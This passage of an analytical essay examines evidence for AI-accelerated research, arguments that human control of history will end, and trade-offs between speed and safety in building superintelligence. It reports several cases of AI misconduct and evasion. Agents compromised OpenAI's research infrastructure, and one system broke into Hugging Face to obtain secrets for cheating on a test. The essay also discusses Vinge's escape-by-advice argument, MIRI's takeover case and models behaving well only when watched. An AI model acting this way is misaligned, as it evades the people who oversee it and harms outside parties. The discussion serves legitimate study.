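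METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If both are true, either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total speed-up increased during the year. The second would be some evidence for a growing speed-up, but the published data don't show which happened.

Anthropic's essay presents METR's time horizon as a sign of acceleration. The horizon used to double every seven months, and now doubles about every four. But the Claude models the essay uses as examples don't show acceleration. Their horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, about four and a half doublings, and then to twelve hours a year after that, only three doublings. The trend across all companies may still have become steeper. Mythos Preview was already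 near the upper end of what METR's test could measure.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Critics have long expected such bottlenecks to appear early. But Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

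In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd extended these figures and projected that Claude would lead the research by the middle of 2027 and that the work would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes Todd, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The rise is steep enough to deserve attention, but it covers only six months, and the first quarter of the work that AI takes over is probably the easiest. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the speed-up in AI research is causing further speed-up.

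### The work that people still do

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that AI improves itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

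The closest test to an independent research project came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 percent after around a week of work. The agents designed all their own experiments, shared their findings with one another, and scored 97 percent.

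The comparison was not quite even, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the two researchers if they worked ordinary forty-hour weeks. But the computing cost only about $18,000, and a company could easily run many such projects at once. A more serious problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of their progress. Salvaggio objects that most research provides no such measure.

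Anthropic tested judgement more directly using real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the model's step in 51 percent of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

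This test is fairly easy to win, since nearly any sensible suggestion may beat a known mistake. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If these rates held in general, the best model would beat researchers more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of their decisions. The gains from one model to the next on the same moments are stronger evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though the models and the judge come from the same company and may share its blind spots.

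Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of original work by AI. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its models' results on several well-known problems, including the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false, and the program Lean verified the proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found with no human input.

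Nobody can dismiss this algorithm as repetition of the training data, because computer scientists had built many other results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. The discovery also weakens Newport's complaint that companies cannot explain where the missing innovations in AI will come from. If AI can find an algorithm that experts had long believed impossible, it might also find better ways to train AI.

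But mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and agreed that it was important, and a computer could check the answer. AI researchers often have to decide which question is worth asking, and may then need weeks of computing on a large training run to learn whether an idea works. The mathematical results show that AI can be creative when the goal is fixed and success is easy to recognize, but they are little evidence of whether it can choose a good research programme.

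Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is now good at that work, so if people only have to choose directions, each of them can direct far more of it than before. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for an explosion unless AI also learns to choose directions. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can teach that.

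People also still decide when to stop. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers made up for about 85 percent of the fall by moving computing to other models, so OpenAI's total research computing barely changed.

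### The companies' interests

Nearly all these data come from companies that benefit when outsiders believe their progress is fast. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that could be the largest ever when METR published its assessment. A company that seems close to automating its own research is more attractive to investors and to the people it wants to hire.

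The same companies also have a reason to understate the speed-up. A large speed-up suggests that they are close to building something dangerous, which invites regulation and can trigger commitments in their own safety policies. For Anthropic, a doubling of the pace was an important threshold. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

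METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The estimates are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, but it can determine whether a company has to act.

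METR is more independent, though not perfectly so. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

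So the companies' figures may be too low as well as too high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress during METR's assessment, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did the same while his company was describing how fast its research was speeding up. These calls suggest that the heads of research are not simply boasting. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

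## The claim that human-controlled history will end

Even proof that an intelligence explosion had begun would not show that people were about to stop directing history. The claim that they will stop is hard to assess because people use it to mean different things: that humans will no longer be able to predict events, will no longer be the most capable agents, or will no longer decide what happens.

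### Prediction, capability and decision

People can lose the ability to predict events without losing control of them. Hardly anyone in 1900 foresaw the twentieth century, yet humans were the most intelligent agents on the planet throughout it and made the decisions that led to its surprises. People can also predict the outcome when they face a superior opponent. A beginner playing chess against a strong program can't guess its next move but can be fairly sure of losing.

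Machines more capable than people would not necessarily make the decisions. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Turing thought people might keep them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but even then we would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it.

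People can also lose control even if no machine surpasses them in intelligence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may finish a task long before its users understand how it did so, and their criticism then comes too late to matter. He compared these users to drivers whose car hits a wall before they can react.

The claim that human-controlled history will end is strictly about who makes the decisions. Unpredictable events and superior machines matter to it as possible causes of humans losing control. People could remain in charge if a brilliant machine were obedient, and they might lose control even to one that is fast but fairly stupid.

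### Vinge's end of the human era

Vinge's 1993 essay combines all three meanings. He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, which he described as a point where "our models must be discarded", and he expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought any of his four routes could lead there, whether from machines or from humans. The thirty years he allowed for the technology ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but his date range runs until 2030.

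The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would feel like about five minutes to the masters. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

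The house example shows that the prisoner has plenty of time to plan, but not that any plan will work. The prisoner learns about the outside world only as fast as the masters supply information, and the masters could use other fast machines to check its advice. Vinge's argument about rules is better because it depends only on safety reducing performance enough to matter in a competition, not on a genius outwitting its guards. That may not be true, since customers also dislike machines that disobey them.

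Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman". A dog's mind running at enormous speed might never reach a human insight, and he expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours about as deeply as ours differ from a dog's. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, so Vinge based his argument on a mind that would be easier to confine than a strongly superhuman one.

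He preferred amplifying human minds. He thought this was probably much easier than building pure AI, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, and that it would let people take part in what came next. His suggestions included better interfaces, direct links to the brain and chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Such teams beat the best chess programs for some years, but the programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

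Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be clearly safer, but admitted that he couldn't show it was. An early reader pointed out that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that had inherited humanity's deadly attitude to competition.

Even in the best future Vinge could imagine, where humans become their own successors, those who stayed unaltered would not really be in charge. They would be treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". But Vinge thought people might still affect the conditions in which the singularity began, and he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

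### Good's docile machine

Good's most famous line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". In the same sentence, he adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but people often leave this out. New Statesman (2023), for example, ends its quotation just before it. Under that condition, people would no longer need to invent things but could still choose which of the machine's inventions to use, so Good was not predicting that they would lose control.

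People would have to rely on the machine's advice about control before they had any other way to control it. If the machine wasn't docile, the advice might be false. In a small-scale version of asking AI for such advice, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Good later gave up his optimism and came to share Vinge's view, for much the same reason. In a 1998 autobiographical note, written in the third person, he recalled his statement that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". According to New Statesman, he thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

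### Merging with machines, or carrying on as before

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge. He predicts that tiny devices will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and that human intelligence will increase about a millionfold by 2045. Control would pass to enhanced humans, but no one would lose it, because they would be the same people who held it before.

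If merging with AI made a person a million times more intelligent, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. The person would still be in control only if the added machinery served their aims, so the problem of controlling AI would remain, now within the person. Vinge wondered how much fellow feeling such an enlarged mind could have for the person it used to be. Superhuman AI may also well arrive long before anyone can merge with it, since Kurzweil's forecasts about brains have been much less accurate than his forecasts about computers.

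Altman expects much less disruption in *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do. He also writes that "the merge happens slowly", and that some people will choose to "plug in" while many will live much as before. He thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about one another and not very much about machines.

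Altman says in his essay that the world needs to solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then spread access to superintelligence widely. People may well stay in control if both happen, but the essay doesn't really argue that they will. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the essay tries to reassure readers when the default is for things to go badly.

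*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and of any realistic way to regain it. According to the paper, this could happen while people remained alive and prosperous. A gentle singularity could therefore end human control without much change in most people's daily lives, including pleasures such as swimming in lakes.

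### How superior ability could end human control

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues for a sudden takeover in four steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals.
3. They will very probably be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

MIRI cites Go as evidence that AI won't stop at the human level, because within a year AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. The worry about wrong goals arises because developers train modern AI until it behaves well instead of writing its goals into it, so they can't be sure what goals it has learned. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence might take control from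 people even if it didn't hate them. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

Although Go is good evidence about AI's capability, it is poor evidence about power because a program can practise Go against itself without anyone's cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki also object that a capable AI does not have to seek power, and that each step from a failure to an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. Extinction is particularly hard to establish because people live all over the world in very different conditions. But the claim that human control will end doesn't require extinction, so a critic who refuted MIRI's conclusion about extinction would still have to address the rest.

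In July 2026, one of OpenAI's systems broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths" to achieve a narrow goal in a test, and had found ways to get secret information that would let it cheat. This supports the view that an AI can cause harm without malice while pursuing a goal. But people had set that goal, and the incident does not show that the system sought power for any larger purpose.

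Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebelled. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens than states that live on taxes. If AI does most of the work, every state could be in that position.

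Each handover would look sensible by itself. A company that kept people in jobs AI did better would lose business, and a government that did so would fall behind its rivals. Culture would change too, as people relied more on AI for news, advice and companionship. These changes would reinforce one another, because those who profited from AI could use the money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained AI.

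Suppose people handed over to AI a tenth of their remaining decisions every year. They would be making about 35 percent of the original number after ten years and about 4 percent after thirty, but no single year would stand out as the one in which they lost control. Altman hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look to us like "very fake jobs", much as ours would look to a subsistence farmer. People may enjoy such jobs, but they won't achieve much by striking if nobody needs their work.

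One objection is that somebody will own the machines. The result might be a dictatorship of shareholders or officials, which would be terrible for everyone else but would still be human control. Defenders of the gradual argument can reply that owners also face competition, so those who insisted on making their own decisions would lose out to those who let the machines decide. That reply is weaker if one owner has already defeated all the others.

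Gradual disempowerment is the more plausible way for humans to lose control, since it requires neither an AI with the wrong goals nor a sudden jump in AI ability. But it is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate decisions without losing control of them. People may keep the right to overrule a system, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

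### Why capability may not bring power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against both kinds of takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give it, and they can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, and they don't think people have to get a system's goals exactly right to stay in charge.

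They also expect change to be slow, because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, saying that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows.

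Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems. That is a good reply to some stories of sudden takeover, but not to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Adoption also isn't slow everywhere. Anthropic reports that GitHub, where developers store much of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Hospitals and courts will probably move much more slowly, but recursive self-improvement would start in software companies.

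Wiener's problem affects supervision too. Engineers at Anthropic already can't review code as fast as AI produces it. Someone who approves work without having time to read it has formal control but isn't deciding much. Supervisors who read everything may lose to competitors who don't, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends partly on whether people can agree not to approve work they haven't read.

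### Whether anyone can slow down

ABC News quotes Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, on why this is difficult. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. So a company can refuse to pause alone even if it sincerely wants everyone to pause.

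In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures:

| Future | People's role in AI research | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls, but today's AI spreads | Much as now | Unlikely |
| AI does most of the research, and the gains compound | Setting directions and judging results | Where the evidence points |
| AI builds its own successors | Mainly oversight and checking | Plausible if trends continue |

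In the second future, people keep control, though perhaps not the people who have it now. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and a government could watch its whole population. In the third future, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound as they built their successors, until people lost control. Alternatively, the models might solve the problem themselves or be wise enough to stop. Anthropic says it doesn't have good intuitions about what such a world would look like.

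Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks verification would be harder than for nuclear missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a silo. A company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

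Amodei had earlier written that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (Amodei, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His request was fairly modest, because if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would only return the company to its pace before October 2025.

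His plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside the leading companies, the US government would let those companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman quickly committed OpenAI to the first part, and both companies have since announced arrangements with outside evaluators. The evaluators can tell the public what is happening but can't stop it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

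Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, also says the risk isn't fixed and depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies. If that is right, Vinge was too fatalistic, and so was Good in his later years. Several companies have said they would like to slow down, but that is not yet evidence that they can.

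The US and Chinese governments have agreed on less. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), though the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Trump still rejected global regulation of AI.

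The day after the summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Someone given only ten seconds to approve a strike would still count as involved. The military agreement doesn't cover AI research or the economy, where gradual disempowerment would happen.

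### Whether people ever controlled history

If control means that humanity as a whole decides where it is going, people have never had it, so AI can't take it away. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and no government chose a war on the scale the First World War reached. Most individuals have also had little control, because kings, owners and generals made the important decisions for them.

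But history has always depended on what people did. Armies needed soldiers to fight and factories needed workers to turn up, so even people without much power could sometimes refuse. Couples who had smaller families also changed the course of world history, though very few were trying to. They slowed population growth, which made the 1960 doomsday forecast wrong.

The most defensible version of the end-of-control claim is therefore that events will stop depending on human cooperation. This is less dramatic than saying people will lose the power to direct events, because they would lose only the power to block them by refusing to cooperate. It also makes gradual disempowerment more central, because that argument is about what happens when nobody needs people's cooperation any more. And it is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a long pause, which would require humanity to direct events more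 deliberately than it usually has. Precedents exist, such as the arms-control treaties that Anthropic cites, but they took decades to build.

### What would settle the dispute

The relevant evidence depends on how humans might lose control. For a sudden takeover, the most useful evidence would show whether harmful behaviour becomes rarer as models get more capable, and whether developers can reliably detect it when a model has reason to hide it. Good results in ordinary tests would not be enough, since a capable system might behave well because it detected that people were watching. A failed takeover would be strong evidence for MIRI's argument, though it would be unwise to wait for one.

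Gradual disempowerment is easier to measure. Researchers could track how much of a government's revenue comes from people's work, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and how long a company or ministry could operate with its AI switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts that people will keep overruling and replacing these systems without too much difficulty. If this became harder every year, that would be strong evidence against their view, even if every system still did what its users asked.

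A verified pause in AI training would be the most direct test of whether people can choose not to hand over control. If laboratories in the United States and China stopped the same kind of training for even a few weeks, and could confirm that the others had stopped, that would be strong evidence against Vinge's claim that competition makes this choice impossible. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence for his claim, because governments often fail to agree on things they could do.

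## The first stated purpose: benefits for people

AI companies put the human-benefit view in their charters, but its earliest version was about survival rather than comfort.

Good tied human survival to the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, then turned to how it might work without first explaining what people needed saving from. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already suggested that American and Soviet machines would probably choose to join into one, which he saw as a possible route to world government. Together, these passages suggest that people face dangers, such as nuclear war, that they aren't clever enough to manage, and that a cleverer machine could manage them in time. This argument works only if the machine is less dangerous than whatever it protects people from, which Good later doubted.

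Kurzweil's purpose is to defeat death. His father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Becker reports that this loss first drew Kurzweil to the subject. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", when each year of progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. If each year added 1.1 years, someone with 20 years left would have 21 left a decade later. In 2024 he said diligent people would reach this point by 2029. He also wants an AI to recreate his father from 50 boxes of papers, some DNA and other people's memories, which might comfort Kurzweil but has no clear benefit for his father.

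Dario Amodei makes the most careful case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that within five to ten years they would make the progress in biology that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. They would prevent or cure nearly all infectious disease, most cancer and most mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150.

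Amodei offers these as guesses, and some go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate they would fall by 87 percent in a century, and the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that gain, as he acknowledges, came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

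### Intelligence as the scarce input

These writers want different things, but they share an argument:

1. People lack many of the things they want because nobody knows how to provide them.
2. Finding out takes intelligence, which is scarce.
3. AI will make intelligence abundant.
4. AI will therefore help people get whatever they want.

Altman adds energy to the list of scarce inputs and says that with plenty of both, "we can theoretically have anything else". The argument is attractive because its supporters don't have to agree on what a good life is. Someone who wants a cure for malaria and someone who wants cheap electricity can support the same project.

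Progress often depends on more than intelligence, however. Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are of little use without planes. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can gradually provide ways around many of these limits, such as replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells. So more intelligence helps with almost everything, but how much it helps varies widely.

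More intelligence also helps less with goods that people compete over. If both sides in a lawsuit have excellent AI lawyers, one side still loses. Altman makes his promise conditional on "good governance", which he mentions only in parentheses. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost automatically but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy. He reasons that it can help dictators with surveillance and propaganda as readily as it can help their opponents.

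### Which benefits need superintelligence

Some of the promised benefits don't require new discoveries. Public health campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and have almost eradicated polio and guinea worm. Better planning could get existing treatments to more people without a system smarter than every doctor. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that can only predict the shapes of proteins, solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades.

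Amodei thinks the big gains will come from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments, rather than from tools like AlphaFold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He concludes that someone clever enough to see the connections could make hundreds of similar discoveries.

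The example is good evidence that people miss things, but it relies on hindsight. Bacteria have thousands of odd features, and most will never become medical tools. A smarter biologist would choose better features to investigate but would still have to test many of them in a laboratory.

Drug development shows which steps intelligence could speed up:

| Stage | What takes the time | How AI could help |
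|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing a drug | Ideas, analysis, laboratory work | A great deal with the thinking, less with growing cells |
| Animal tests | Waiting for effects to appear | Little, unless cell tests or simulations can replace them |
| Human trials | Recruiting patients and following them | Better drugs need smaller trials, but slow effects stay slow |
| Approval | Reviewing evidence, paperwork | Faster review, if regulators allow it |
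| Delivery | Manufacturing, clinics, public trust | Better planning, but someone has to pay |

Suppose a new drug takes five years to design, one to test in animals, and seven to get through trials and approval. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 13 years to 8.5, which is still a long wait for someone who needs the drug today.

AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the wait for them. Ten times as many good candidates could go through trials at once, if hospitals could run the trials and enough patients volunteered. AI might also choose better candidates. If half the drugs that entered trials worked, instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs.

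More effective drugs are also easier to test. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. The first Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But Covid was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take longer, because researchers would have to wait for enough participants to develop the disease.

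Ageing seems the worst case, since it takes decades. Amodei hopes for a measurement that reliably shows how fast someone is ageing, so that researchers can learn within months whether a drug works. Even without such a measurement, a dramatic success would be obvious within a year. About 5 percent of 80-year-olds die each year. If a treatment gave a thousand of them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about one would die in the first year instead of 50. But a one-year trial would not show whether the effect lasted a century or whether the treatment caused cancer after 30 years.

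This example doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that slow experiments and similar limits will make this matter less than people imagine. He rejects the idea that a singularity would transform the world in days. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for AI to stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years. That is a fair criticism of his forecast, but it doesn't show that the cures depend on AI being smarter than that.

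The best-developed version of the human-benefit view gives little reason to want an intelligence explosion, but it does require very capable AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on risks, Amodei defines powerful AI as he did when he described its benefits, so he worries about the same kind of system that he expects to cure diseases.

### Whether the benefits justify haste

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, and so live about another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure,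 launching it now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. A third option is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

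(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the fall in risk saves more expected life than people lose by dying in the meantime. The rule gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

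In the model, a short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, but an early launch is best if safety hardly improves, even when the danger is enormous, because waiting achieves little. In the top right cell, the best choice is to wait 14 years and then launch with a 69 percent chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways, for instance by letting people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. He also supposes that safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan requires that someone can stop at the last moment. He notes that a leading company could pause on its own only until its rivals caught up, and that any current lead is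 a matter of months.

The model's death rate is also too high for a short wait. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5 percent of them die each year. But the actual 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the lower rate, someone facing a 50 percent risk that halves every year should wait between five and six years instead of about four.

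A bigger problem is that the model counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had considered everyone who might ever live. He calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He argued that speed competes with safety only if we care solely about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

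In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is appalled by Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, partly because it leaves out future people. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse its perspective as the whole truth about ethics, but considers it worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

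The disagreement about consent depends on whether a death from old age counts the same as a death caused by an AI project. A life expectancy calculation counts them equally. Haggstrom can answer that building superintelligence imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, while nobody imposes old age on anyone. But a government that banned the research would also be choosing for dying people who might otherwise have lived, and they might not agree to that either.

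Even if some risk were acceptable, the people who decide when to deploy AGI might accept too much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The head of an AI company also stands to gain money and fame from being first.

The deaths are a strong reason not to delay forever, and critics of AI too often leave them out, but they are a much weaker reason to race. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, which favour speed, waiting several years is often best when the danger is large and safety research is progressing well.

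### Who would receive the benefits

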